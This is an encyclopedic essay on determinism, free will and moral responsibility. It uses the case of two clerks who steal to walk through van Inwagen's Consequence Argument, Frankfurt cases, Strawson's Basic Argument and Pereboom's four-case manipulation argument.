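# Determinism, moral responsibility and the unequal distribution of agency

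## What determinism, free will and moral responsibility mean

The problem of free will is whether people control their actions in the way required to deserve blame or praise. It arises because human actions have causes, which themselves have causes, going back to before anyone now alive was born. Ancient Greek philosophers disagreed about it. Leucippus and Democritus described a world of atoms moving along necessary paths. Chrysippus, a Stoic, held that an action is still a person's own when its causes operate through that person, while Epicurus thought free action required some break in the necessity.

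Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question from how much control people have compared with one another. People vary in how well they deliberate, plan ahead and carry out their decisions, and some of the causes (genes, care in childhood, schooling, health, money) affect them before they have made any choices. Arguments about punishment and income often treat the two questions as one. But someone can believe that nobody deserves blame without believing that some people have more control than others, and vice versa, so it helps to define the terms first.

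### Determinism and what people confuse with it

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix one possible future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, this requires the world to have a complete and sharp state at every moment, and laws of nature that hold at all places and times. The world is deterministic if the full description of the world at time t, S(t), together with the laws, L, logically entails S(t′) for every later time t′.

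The description has to cover the whole world, because anything it omits could later change the outcome. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright blue star, Sirius, catches her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not determine that she would stay, because the star's light had not yet entered the solar system.

Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does, because the gods will or foresee them, or because the universe has some built-in purpose. Determinism doesn't imply this. If a sick man is fated to recover, he recovers whether or not he sees a doctor. In a deterministic world, he may recover because he saw a doctor, and would have died if he hadn't. His deliberation about whether to go is then one of the causes of his recovery, even though it has causes of its own.

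Determinism also does not mean that anyone could predict the future. The confusion goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in the early nineteenth century imagined an intelligence that knew every force and every position in nature and could calculate all that would follow. No being inside the world could do this calculation. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting state grow until forecasts fail, even if every step follows strictly from the one before. Conversely, some things are easy to predict even in a world without determinism. A casino can forecast its yearly takings even if each spin of the wheel is pure chance.

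For arguments about upbringing, the most important confusion is between determinism and the weaker claim that behaviour has natural causes. The encyclopedia compares two explanations of why a man called Ted goes to the fridge for a beer. In the first, he goes because the game is on, he is a bit thirsty, and he enjoyed a beer on other Saturdays. This explanation holds only if nothing interferes, such as a phone call with terrible news. In the second, he goes because the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature entail that he does. Only the second is an instance of determinism, and psychology deals in explanations of the first kind. If neglect in childhood makes an adult more likely to lash out, the adult's temper has a natural cause, but it does not follow that any particular outburst was inevitable. No study of childhood, however good, could show that determinism is true.

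### The positions

"Free will" has no single agreed meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), many contemporary philosophers use it for whatever control over action a person needs in order to be morally responsible. Others use it for the ability to have acted differently. The main positions differ over whether the control needed for moral responsibility could exist in a deterministic world and whether anyone has it.

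| Position | Affirms | Denies | A defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard determinism | Determinism is true, and it rules out free will and moral responsibility | That anyone deserves blame or praise | Baron d'Holbach; today Robert Sapolsky |
| Hard incompatibilism | We lack the free will needed for deserved blame, whether or not determinism is true | Compatibilism and libertarianism alike | Derk Pereboom |
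| Compatibilism | Free will, or moral responsibility, can exist even if determinism is true | That determinism alone would excuse everyone | Daniel Dennett |
| Libertarianism | Free will exists and requires determinism to be false | That anyone could act freely in a deterministic world | Robert Kane |

Libertarianism in this sense is unrelated to the political doctrine. Libertarians and hard determinists are both incompatibilists, meaning they think determinism and free will exclude each other, but libertarians reject determinism while hard determinists reject free will. Compatibilists can stay neutral about whether determinism is true because they think its truth does not settle whether people are free.

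Hard determinism was classically stated in the age of Newtonian physics and has few defenders left among philosophers, largely because of quantum mechanics. It has more support among general readers. *Do We Have Free Will?* (Rome, 2025) reviews two popular books by neuroscientists, published in the same year. Sapolsky's *Determined* argues that an unbroken chain of causes rules out free will, while Kevin Mitchell's *Free Agents* draws on much the same sciences to defend it. Among philosophers who doubt moral responsibility, hard incompatibilism has mostly replaced hard determinism. Dennett debated hard incompatibilism with Gregg Caruso, who took the sceptical side, in their 2021 book *Just Deserts*. Both accepted for the debate that the remote past and the laws of nature allow only one possible future, but they still disagreed about free will and what wrongdoers deserve.

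Most philosophers share Dennett's compatibilism. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. In PhilPapers' *Free will* tally, 59.2% of the 1,758 who answered the question on free will accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% no free will. Most of the rest were undecided or held some other or mixed view. Opinion changed little between 2009 and 2020. Among teachers at similar sets of departments who chose a single option, PhilPapers found that support for compatibilism rose from 59.1% to 62.8% and support for no free will fell from 12.2% to 10.0%.

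These figures are a less reliable guide to views about blame than they appear. The option "no free will" groups hard determinists with hard incompatibilists, and the question did not mention desert. Bruce Waller, for example, believes in free will but rejects moral responsibility.

### Being responsible, in four senses

Much of the disagreement over responsibility comes from using one word for several things. Being responsible can simply mean being the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion, but it may be wrong to blame them for it.

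Being answerable is more demanding. A person is answerable for an act when it reflects their own judgement, so that others can fairly ask, "Why did you decide to do that?" or "Did you think it was right?" Thomas Scanlon and Hilary Bok developed this idea, and Pereboom, who denies that anyone deserves blame, accepts it. He thinks there are good reasons to call wrongdoers to account, all based on what the conversation might achieve: it protects potential victims, can repair a relationship, and may improve the wrongdoer.

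Waller distinguishes this from "take-charge responsibility", which means making and managing one's own decisions. A woman who agrees to organise a conference, for example, takes charge of inviting speakers and booking the rooms. Most people would say she deserves blame if the conference fails because she was lazy, but hardly anyone would if a snowstorm keeps the speakers away. Sceptics such as Waller reply that her laziness also came from factors outside her control, so even then, whether she deserves blame is a separate question from whether she took charge. Saul Smilansky and some others disagree, and think that taking responsibility makes a person morally responsible.

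The sceptics deny that anyone deserves blame or praise in what Pereboom calls the "basic" sense. A person is morally responsible for a wrong act in this sense if, having understood that it was wrong, they would deserve blame just for having done it, and not because blaming them would deter others or because everyone has agreed to a system of penalties. One test for belief in basic desert involves an all-knowing judge who deals with people after death, when reward and punishment can do no further good. Anyone who thinks the judge should treat the cruel even slightly worse than the kind believes in basic desert.

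The dispute concerns this sense of responsibility. A government that fines speeding drivers only to slow traffic doesn't need a view on the dispute, and neither does a parent who asks a child for an explanation. But the boundary between being answerable and being blameworthy is less clear than the definitions suggest. Scanlon and several other philosophers hold that blame is fitting whenever an act expresses someone's judgement, even if a terrible upbringing shaped that judgement. They therefore see the two as much closer than Pereboom does.

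### Why physics does not end the dispute

If determinism is false, so is hard determinism. Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Reframing the Free Will Debate* that determinism is false. Determinism requires the world to have a perfectly precise state at each instant and that state to have only one possible successor. On their reading of quantum mechanics, neither condition holds. They take Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that a particle never has both an exact position and an exact momentum, not just that our instruments can't measure both. They also hold that when a quantum system settles into one of its possible states, the outcome is random, with a probability for each state.

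Potter and colleagues dispute the assumption, held by many philosophers, that the randomness of atoms averages out in anything as large as a brain. They argue that a large molecule in a cell undergoes around 10<sup>14</sup> collisions a second, each slightly indefinite, and that small differences grow in chaotic systems, which they take to include nervous systems. On their account, a brain always has several physically possible futures. They then ask how an organism brings about the future it wants when so many others could have happened, and answer that its large-scale organisation constrains what its parts do.

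Quantum mechanics, however, has a deterministic reading. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (Allori and Bricmont, 2025) defends a theory that Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm revived in 1952. In this theory, particles always have definite positions, and their motion is guided by the wave function, which in the textbook theory yields only probabilities. Both follow deterministic laws. The theory's predictions are still probabilistic because nobody can find out the particles' exact starting positions. They are the same as the textbook theory's predictions, so no ordinary quantum experiment can show which theory is right.

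Bell's theorem excludes only hidden-variable theories whose variables act locally, although Potter and colleagues say it seems to rule out hidden-variable theories in general. It does not exclude the de Broglie–Bohm theory, which John Bell himself did a great deal to popularise, because in that theory a particle's velocity depends on where all the other particles are at that moment. Gibney (2025), in *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*, reported a *Nature* survey that found physicists widely divided over how to interpret quantum mechanics. According to Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything*, only 7% chose the de Broglie–Bohm theory, while 15% chose the many-worlds interpretation, in which the wave function also evolves deterministically. Whether determinism is true remains an open question.

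It is doubtful how much free will depends on whether determinism is true. Allori and Bricmont imagine a world of chance in which one of them has a 40% probability of typing a certain sentence and a 60% probability of typing something else. The future is open, but if the laws of chance settle which sentence appears, the writer has no more control than in a deterministic world. Libertarians reply that the writer settles it, and Potter and colleagues think their account of the brain shows how that might happen. Hard incompatibilists think no such reply works, so they can hold their view without knowing whether the world is deterministic.

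The philosopher Bernard Williams (1985), in *How Free Does the Will Need to Be?*, declared it beyond reasonable doubt that the problem of free will is not about determinism. He found it much more plausible that science could give strong natural explanations of what people think and do than that determinism holds for the whole universe, and he thought the mere possibility of such explanations was enough to raise the problem. For example, if biology and psychology could explain a theft by conditions the thief never chose, a little randomness in the atoms would not remove doubts about the thief's responsibility.

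Russell (2020), in *Free Will & the Tragic Predicament*, explains that Williams split the problem in two. Williams thought that there can be genuine choice and intentional action in a world where such explanations hold. He was far more sceptical that our ideas of blame and moral responsibility can survive in that world as they stand.

### Two claims about two people

Williams opened his lecture by observing that the free will of the traditional problem, if it exists at all, does not come in degrees, whereas freedom in the everyday sense obviously does. The same difference separates the two claims at issue, and a single case can illustrate it.

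Anna and Mark are clerks at the same firm, and both are a month behind with the rent. Each is alone one evening with an unlocked cash box and takes the money, knowing that this is theft. Anna grew up in a home with savings and steady routines. She finished school, has a sister who would lend her the rent, and is used to making plans and keeping to them. Mark grew up in a series of foster homes and left school at fifteen. He has nobody to borrow from, and few of his plans have worked out.

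One claim is that neither Anna nor Mark deserves blame, because their decisions came from causes they did not choose. Some who defend this claim add that a person would have to have made their own character to deserve blame. The claim applies equally to both clerks, regardless of Anna's advantages.

The other claim is that Anna had more practical agency than Mark. She was better placed to recognise the reasons against stealing and act on them (a capacity philosophers call reasons-responsiveness), and to work out another way of paying the rent and carry it through. She also had a real alternative in her sister's loan. She had not earned the advantages that put her in this position. A compatibilist can accept all of this but must still decide whether Mark deserves less blame than Anna. A hard determinist holds that neither deserves any blame, so the difference in their agency cannot make one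 more blameworthy than the other.

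## Whether determinism leaves anyone able to act otherwise

People usually withdraw blame when they learn that someone could not have acted differently. If a pedestrian steps in front of a car so suddenly that no human being could have swerved in time, nobody blames the driver. The most familiar argument for hard determinism extends this excuse to everything anyone does:

1. A person deserves blame for an act only if they could have acted otherwise.
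2. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have acted otherwise.
3. Determinism is true.
4. Therefore, nobody ever deserves blame.

Physicists have not settled whether determinism is true. The other two premises are philosophical, and someone can accept either without the other. For example, a philosopher might think that Anna could not have left the money in the cash box if determinism is true, but that she would still deserve blame for taking it.

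### The Consequence Argument

Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument is the best-known argument that determinism rules out acting otherwise. He thought of it in 1965, while he was a graduate student. In *Thinking about Free Will*, he says he struggled to publish it because referees thought its conclusion was known to be false. It appeared in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975).

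The argument is that if determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world long before we were born. Neither that past nor the laws are up to us, so what follows from them, including what we do now, is not up to us either.

Van Inwagen's book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) includes a formal version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) examines in detail. It uses an operator, N. "Np" means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. Two rules govern it:

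- **Alpha:** if p is logically necessary, then Np.
- **Beta:** if Np, and N(if p then q), then Nq.

Beta transfers powerlessness from one fact to another. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun will explode, or about whether all life on Earth will end if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether all life on Earth will end.

In the case of Anna's theft, let H be a complete description of the world at some moment before people existed, L all the laws of nature, and P the statement that Anna takes the money. □ means "it is logically necessary that", and → means "if … then".

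| Step | In symbols | In words | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((H & L) → P) | That past and those laws together entail that Anna takes the money | Determinism |
| 2 | □(H → (L → P)) | That past entails that, if those laws hold, Anna takes the money | Step 1, reworded |
| 3 | N(H → (L → P)) | No one has a choice about this connection | Step 2 and Alpha |
| 4 | NH | No one has a choice about the remote past | Premise |
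| 5 | N(L → P) | No one has a choice about whether, if those laws hold, Anna takes the money | Steps 3 and 4, and Beta |
| 6 | NL | No one has a choice about the laws | Premise |
| 7 | NP | No one, including Anna, has a choice about whether she takes the money | Steps 5 and 6, and Beta |

The same steps work for any act, good or bad.

Van Inwagen accepts that the past and the laws could have been different. His premises are only that nobody can do anything about them, and he uses Beta to infer that nobody can do anything about Anna's act either. This argument is easy to confuse with a different, fallacious one, which concludes that it must rain tomorrow from the premises "necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, it will rain tomorrow" and "it is true that it will rain tomorrow".

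### The untossed coin

Beta turned out to be invalid. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson pointed out that Alpha and Beta together imply that if no one has a choice about p, and no one has a choice about q, then no one has a choice about p and q together. The derivation starts from the logical truth that if p, then if q, then both. Alpha puts N in front of this, and two uses of Beta then give N(p & q).

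They found a case in which this further rule fails. Imagine a fair coin that nobody tossed, though someone could have. It did not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. For the same reason, nobody had a choice about its not landing tails. But someone did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because they could have tossed it. Alpha seems beyond doubt, so the fault must be in Beta.

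Van Inwagen conceded the point and changed the meaning of the operator. He now calls a truth "untouchable" if no human being has ever been able to act in such a way that, if they had, it might have been false. The word "might" matters because the coin might have landed heads if someone had tossed it, so the truth that it did not land heads is not untouchable.

After this experience van Inwagen was less confident in the new rule than he had been in the old one. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, proved the new rule valid using a small part of the standard logic of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened. Suppose p would still be true if anyone did any of the things they are able to do, and the same goes for "if p then q". Then q would still be true, because it follows from the other two.

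The repair makes the premises more technical, however, and Hausmann admits that the new definition has odd results. A barber who can shave himself, and does, counts as able to make it false that 2 + 2 = 5, merely because he shaves himself and 2 + 2 = 5 is false. This does not undermine the argument, since H and L are truths, but "untouchable" no longer quite matches the everyday idea of having no choice. The argument is now valid, and the dispute has moved to whether the past and the laws are untouchable in this sense.

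### Whether Anna would have to break a law of nature

David Lewis gave the most influential reason for doubting the Consequence Argument. In a 1981 paper, he treated it as an attempt to reduce compatibilism to absurdity. Suppose that determinism is true, and that Anna took the money but could have left it. The past and the laws of nature together determined that she would take it. So if she had left it, either the past or the laws would have been different. It seems to follow that Anna was able to change the past or the laws, which is absurd.

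Lewis accepted everything except the last step. He argued that Anna was able to do something such that, had she done it, a law of nature would have been broken, but that this did not make her able to break a law. If she had left the money, history would have run exactly as it did until shortly before her decision. Then some small event, perhaps a few neurons firing differently, would have departed from the actual laws, and she would have left the box alone. She would not have caused the departure, because it would have come before her decision. By contrast, someone who could throw a stone faster than light would be able to break a law, because the stone's flight would itself break it.

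Some philosophers prefer to keep the laws fixed when they consider what would have happened. They would say that if Anna had left the money, the past would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang. She would not have caused that difference either.

Lewis's distinction creates a problem for the premise that no one has a choice about the laws. If the premise means that nobody can cause the laws to be different, it is true, but it does not follow that Anna could not have caused the money to stay in the box. That conclusion does follow if the premise means that nobody can do anything such that the laws would have been different, but a compatibilist can deny the premise in that sense. Lewis was answering the 1975 version of the argument, which did not use Beta. Partly for that reason, it remains unclear which step he meant to reject, as Šuster observes in *Arguing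 about Free Will*.

In *Ginet's Principle* (2025), van Inwagen replies with the case of Tim. At five o'clock the past and the laws of nature already settle that Tim will have a third martini at 7:07. The next day, a compatibilist who believes in determinism tells him that he could have stopped at two. Van Inwagen thinks this credits Tim with the power to work miracles. He compares Tim to someone far from Jerusalem, who could be there in thirty seconds only by a miracle, even though no law of nature forbids being there then and anyone who had set out earlier might be. He thinks Tim is in the same position because Tim will not refuse the third martini unless something happens first that is causally impossible as things stand.

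Van Inwagen also suggests the best answer to this, which is that a compatibilist can admit that Tim has such an ability but call it harmless because he will never use it. A window pane may be determined never to break, but it would still break if a brick hit it, and in that case it would not have been determined never to break. Van Inwagen does not think either side can refute the other, and he claims only to have listed the drawbacks of compatibilism.

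The disagreement is about how the past and the laws of nature limit what people can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways of understanding the limit. We may lack the power to cause changes in the past and the laws, in which case a person might still have been able to act otherwise. Or we may be able to do only what fits the actual past and the actual laws, in which case no one could have acted otherwise if determinism is true. Common sense does not clearly favour either. Compatibilists have tried to avoid the choice, but *No Easy Compatibilism* examines three recent attempts, by Christian List, Ned Markosian and Scott Sehon, and finds that each tacitly gives up the fixity of the past or of the laws.

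### What it means to be able to do something

Lewis argued that compatibilists need not credit people with incredible powers, but he did not explain what an ordinary ability is. *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* argues that he needs a broadly conditional account of ability to fill this gap, because his own view of laws does not otherwise let him rule out that people are able to perform miracles.

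The oldest account of that kind is the conditional analysis, which goes back to David Hume. On this view, "Anna could have left the money" means "if Anna had chosen to leave the money, she would have left it". This can be true even if determinism is true, since nothing physically prevented her from leaving it. The analysis would also explain why we have no choice about the past or the laws of nature, since trying to change them would achieve nothing.

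Two kinds of case count against the view that a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they chose or tried to. Keith Lehrer imagined someone who is offered a bowl of red sweets but has a pathological horror of them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to, so he is unable to take one. J. L. Austin described the opposite case, in which a golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. The golfer tried and missed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried, even though he was able to.

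Many compatibilists have therefore dropped the simple conditional and turned to dispositions such as fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it will not break if someone drops it. Similarly, a golfer who sometimes misses short putts can still have the ability to hole them, as long as he succeeds in enough of the relevant cases. Kadri Vihvelin holds that free will is a bundle of such dispositions, including dispositions to choose in response to reasons. The man with the horror of red sweets lacks one of them, at least for red sweets. Anna presumably had the whole bundle. A glass can be fragile even if it is determined never to break, and Anna could likewise keep her abilities in a deterministic world.

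The main objection is that abilities and dispositions differ in who or what settles the outcome. Anna is supposed to settle what happens when she decides about the money, whereas a glass that falls and breaks does not settle anything. If her decision is only a disposition responding to the right stimulus, it is hard to see how she settles it. A defender can answer that she does so by weighing her reasons. Critics then raise the same difficulty about the weighing, asking whether she can control it or whether it is just another disposition at work.

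Incompatibilists can grant that Anna kept her general capacity for honesty that evening, as a pianist keeps her skill when there is no piano in the room. But they doubt that she could have used it then, given everything that had already happened. Compatibilists reply that she had the opportunity as well as the capacity, since nothing prevented her from closing the box. This is the same disagreement about the past and the laws of nature, and appealing to dispositions cannot resolve it by itself. The appeal is more useful for comparing people such as Anna and Mark, who may differ in how reliably they respond to reasons.

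### Frankfurt's case

Until 1969 most philosophers on both sides of the free will debate assumed that nobody deserves blame for an act they could not have avoided. Harry Frankfurt called this the principle of alternate possibilities and offered a counterexample.

Black wants Jones to shoot a neighbour. He is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide, and he would rather keep his plan hidden, so he waits. If he sees that Jones is about to decide against the shooting, he will make Jones decide in favour of it, by hypnosis or by interfering directly with his brain. Jones decides to shoot for reasons of his own and does so, without Black ever intervening.

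In Frankfurt's example, Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stopped him from doing anything else. But Black's presence played no part in bringing the act about, so Jones seems just as much to blame as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt concluded that being unable to act otherwise excuses people only when it is the sole reason they acted as they did.

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet objected that the case depends on how Black knows what Jones will decide. Suppose Jones always blushes shortly before deciding to shoot, and Black watches for the blush. If the blush or its cause determines the decision, Frankfurt cannot assume that Jones is to blame, because incompatibilists deny that people are to blame for determined decisions. But if the blush only makes the decision likely, Jones could blush and then decide not to shoot. Black would have no time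 to prevent this, so Jones would have had an alternative.

John Martin Fischer defends the case even if the blush determines Jones's decision. He argues only that if Jones is not to blame, the reason cannot be that Black removed Jones's alternatives, because Black made no difference to what happened. Fischer does not assume from the start that Jones is to blame, so further argument is needed to show whether determinism excuses Jones for some other reason.

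Other philosophers have built cases in which no sign determines the decision. In one by Derk Pereboom, Joe is tempted to claim a tax deduction that he knows is illegal. He can decide against it only if he first pays close attention to the moral reasons, and even then he might go ahead. A device in his brain would detect such attention and make him decide to cheat. Joe never pays that much attention, so the device does nothing and he cheats on his own. Nothing determined his choice, but he could not have avoided deciding to cheat. He could have paid more attention, and critics say he is really to blame for failing to do so. Pereboom answers that this alternative cannot explain why Joe deserves blame for cheating, because more attention would not by itself have kept him honest, and Joe had no idea that it would affect his guilt.

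Compatibilists are also divided about Frankfurt. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, written by a compatibilist, argues that his strategy is a bad one and that nobody who begins with the common-sense principle should change their mind because of such stories. Those who explain abilities by dispositions can add that Black leaves Jones's abilities intact, just as a glass remains fragile when someone stands ready to catch it.

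In *Thinking about Free Will*, van Inwagen takes the unusual position that the principle Frankfurt attacked is either false or meaningless, because people are responsible for the consequences of their acts and not for the acts themselves. He replaces it with the principle that a person is responsible for a state of affairs only if they could at some time have acted so that it did not obtain. He thinks no version of Frankfurt's case refutes this principle, though others disagree.

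Van Inwagen's principle allows people to be blamed for things they could not have avoided at the time, if they could have avoided them earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to swerve in time to miss a pedestrian, but he was able to avoid driving drunk. A corrupt middle-aged politician may be unable to refuse a safe bribe, but he is still responsible for the resulting deaths in an unsafe building if, as a young man, he freely made the choices that corrupted him. Van Inwagen needs to trace blame to earlier choices because he believes that people act freely only when they deliberate and find no obvious answer, so free acts are rare at best. Dennett thanked him for this "lovely *reductio*" of incompatibilism. If determinism is true and the Consequence Argument is sound, even those rare choices were not free, and neither the politician nor the driver is responsible.

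### Semicompatibilism

Fischer's own position, semicompatibilism, is that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility even if it rules out the ability to act otherwise. Semicompatibilists can therefore accept the Consequence Argument, or leave it undecided, without giving up blame. They judge responsibility by how the act came about. Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that, for a person to be responsible, the act must come from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons. On this view, Anna may deserve blame because she took the money for her own reasons and through such a capacity, whether or not she could have left it.

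Frankfurt's case does not by itself show that Anna can be to blame if determinism is true. Jones may be to blame because Black never intervened in his decision, whereas determinism implies that causes in the remote past produced Anna's decision to take the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this difference as the starting point for a reply to Frankfurt. Semicompatibilists therefore need a separate argument that such causes do not excuse her. Pereboom agrees with them that blame does not depend on having alternatives, but he thinks determinism would excuse her because the causes of her decision ultimately lie outside her control.

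The popularity of this approach affects how to read surveys of philosophers. As van Inwagen points out, many who now call themselves compatibilists mean only that responsibility is compatible with determinism. They do not reject incompatibilism in his sense, the view that determinism rules out the ability to act otherwise. So the compatibilist majority in the PhilPapers survey does not show that most philosophers think the Consequence Argument fails.

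### What a hard determinist has to defend

A hard determinist who relies on the Consequence Argument can now trust its logic. They still have to defend both determinism and the demanding claim that nobody can do anything such that, if they had done it, the past or the laws would have been different. Many people find this claim obvious, but a compatibilist can use Lewis's distinction to reject it without believing that anyone can change the past or break a law. The hard determinist also has to show that blame requires the ability to act otherwise, or at least some earlier free choice, as van Inwagen believes.

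The claim about blame is the more vulnerable of the two. Frankfurt's critics have not shown that every version of his case fails, and even van Inwagen thinks the simple principle is false if it means anything. But a hard determinist does not need the principle. They can accept Frankfurt's conclusion and argue, as Pereboom does, that Anna deserves no blame because of where her decision came from. The question is then whether she would have to be the source of her own character to deserve blame.

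## Whether blame requires having made one's own character

Anna took the money from the cash box because of what she wanted and cared about that evening. If she had been more scrupulous, or readier to ask her sister for help, she would have left it. Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that she could deserve blame only if she were also responsible for being the kind of person who would take it, and that nobody can be responsible for what kind of person they are. His argument would apply equally if determinism were false.

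### The Basic Argument

Strawson calls this the Basic Argument. In Anna's case it goes like this:

1. When Anna acts for a reason, what she does depends on what she is like mentally, including her values and desires.
2. So she is truly responsible for what she does only if she is truly responsible for what she is like, at least in the respects that matter to the act.
3. She is truly responsible for what she is like only if she consciously chose to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
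4. She could make that choice only in the light of preferences and values she already had. Call these P1.
5. So she must also be truly responsible for having P1, which means that she must have chosen P1.
6. She could choose P1 only in the light of still earlier preferences and values, P2, and so on without end.
7. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

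Suppose Anna is unscrupulous because she decided at eighteen to toughen up, and she decided that because she was ambitious and hated being cheated. If she never chose to be ambitious, she is not truly responsible for what her ambition led her to become. If she did choose it, the same question arises about whatever moved her to choose it.

Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but argues that whether they try, and how far they succeed, depends on what heredity and experience have already made them. Chance may also play a part, but nobody is responsible for chance events either. The argument also applies to the self proposed by the philosopher C. A. Campbell, which stands apart from a person's character and can overrule it. That self would decide as it does because of its own nature, which it did not create.

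Strawson's "true" responsibility is very close to Pereboom's "basic" desert. Strawson illustrates it with the idea that someone could justly suffer eternal torment in hell. Some critics find this illustration confusing, because a person might deserve blame without deserving anything so terrible.

Compatibilists reject the crucial second step because they think a person can be responsible for an act simply by doing it without compulsion, threats or the like, however they came to be who they are. Strawson agrees that people can be responsible in this weaker sense. But he denies that this kind of responsibility could make punishment ultimately just, and thinks punishing people for their actions is no more just than punishing them for the colour of their hair.

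His evidence for the second step is mostly that people find it compelling. He cites Kant and Sartre, who held that people create their own characters, and suspects they believed this because they were sure of their own responsibility and saw what it would require. He also reports that in fifteen years only two of his students had rejected the argument. This suggests that the second step is attractive, but people can find a false principle attractive.

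### Betty and the basement

Alfred Mele replied to Strawson in 1995 with the example of Betty, a six-year-old who is afraid of the basement. She knows that nobody has ever come to harm there, and her older sister isn't scared of it. Betty decides that her fear is babyish, so she keeps visiting the basement until the fear goes away. She has deliberately changed something about herself because of beliefs and desires she already had, and she could have done this without having chosen any of them.

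Mele thinks that Strawson's argument treats freedom as something that one free act must pass on to the next, which would make a first free act impossible. He suggests instead that freedom emerges as a child develops, much as a baby who cannot speak becomes a fluent speaker. Betty's success in overcoming one fear may also make her more confident and lead her to tackle others, so that her own free acts gradually shape her character.

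Robert Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, extends this to responsibility. A child who can recognise reasons and act on them is only slightly responsible for what she does. As she makes more choices, she becomes more responsible for her character, and therefore for the acts that come from it, until she counts as fully responsible. There is no regress, because the process begins with abilities she was not responsible for.

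If this account is right, people can come to act freely without having made an endless series of choices, but the claim that they then deserve blame needs a separate argument. In *The Basic Argument against Moral Responsibility*, Waller (2011) admires Mele's account of freedom but still rejects moral responsibility. Waller agrees that the adult Betty has largely made herself, but argues that she did so with abilities she was lucky to start with. She had the confidence to go down to the basement, while a slightly less confident brother might have waited for the fear to pass. Waller therefore objects that avoiding the regress does not make blame fair.

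Hartman also attacks the second step, arguing that common sense does not clearly support it. People praise a man who stops to help a beggar even if he is kind only because his parents brought him up well. Hartman also thinks the requirement is absurdly strong. Even someone who had lived forever and made infinitely many choices would not meet it, because at some point they would have to become responsible for their character by an act for which they were already responsible. He concludes that either moral responsibility has no such requirement, or Strawson has disproved a kind of responsibility that nobody ever believed in.

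Hartman suspects that so many people find the second step convincing because they generalise from extreme cases, such as Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, a dictator's son who grows up to share his father's cruel values. JoJo seems at least partly excused because his upbringing left him unable to see how much moral reasons matter. But other kinds of luck give people the ability to understand moral reasons and control what they do, and Hartman sees no reason why luck of that sort should excuse anyone.

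A sceptic will instead say that JoJo is excused because he did not choose the influences that made him cruel. Both explanations fit his case, but they lead to different conclusions about Anna, who fully understands that stealing is wrong but did not choose the influences that shaped her. To decide between them, it would help to find someone who has all the abilities compatibilists require and still seems blameless.

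### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom tries to provide such a person. He imagines a Professor Plum, who murders Ms White for selfish reasons. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, lists four conditions that Plum meets, each of which some compatibilists have thought enough for free action. His decision flows from his character without constraint. He is content to be moved by the desires that move him. His thinking responds to reasons, at least moderately well. And he is able to understand moral reasons and to control his behaviour accordingly. Pereboom then describes four ways in which Plum might come to make the decision:

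- **Case 1:** Just before Plum starts to think about what to do, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. They know that this will lead him to decide on murder, which he would not otherwise have done.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, though not always. They do not interfere after that, and his selfish reasoning leads him to murder White.
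- **Case 3:** Nobody programmed Plum, but his family and community trained him rigorously to reason in the same way.
- **Case 4:** Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and he kills White for the same selfish reasons.

Pereboom expects most people to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between each case and the next could make Plum responsible in one but not the other, and concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases. He denies that the scientists' intentions matter, because Plum would seem just as blameless if a machine that had formed by chance had done the same thing to him.

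Compatibilists have replied in two ways, which Michael McKenna called "soft-line" and "hard-line". In a soft-line reply, they accept that Plum is blameless in Case 1 but point to a relevant difference between that case and ordinary life. In a hard-line reply, they accept that he is responsible even in Case 1.

Buckareff takes the soft line, arguing that in Case 1 the decision is not really Plum's own intentional act. He compares it to Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads someone's intentions and decides whether to produce the matching movements in their body. Ordinary deterministic causes do not pass through another person's intentions in this way. Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, also argues that the manipulation undermines Plum's agency. According to Matheson's *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (2015), Demetriou's criticism led Pereboom to weaken his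 argument considerably, though Matheson thinks he had no need to.

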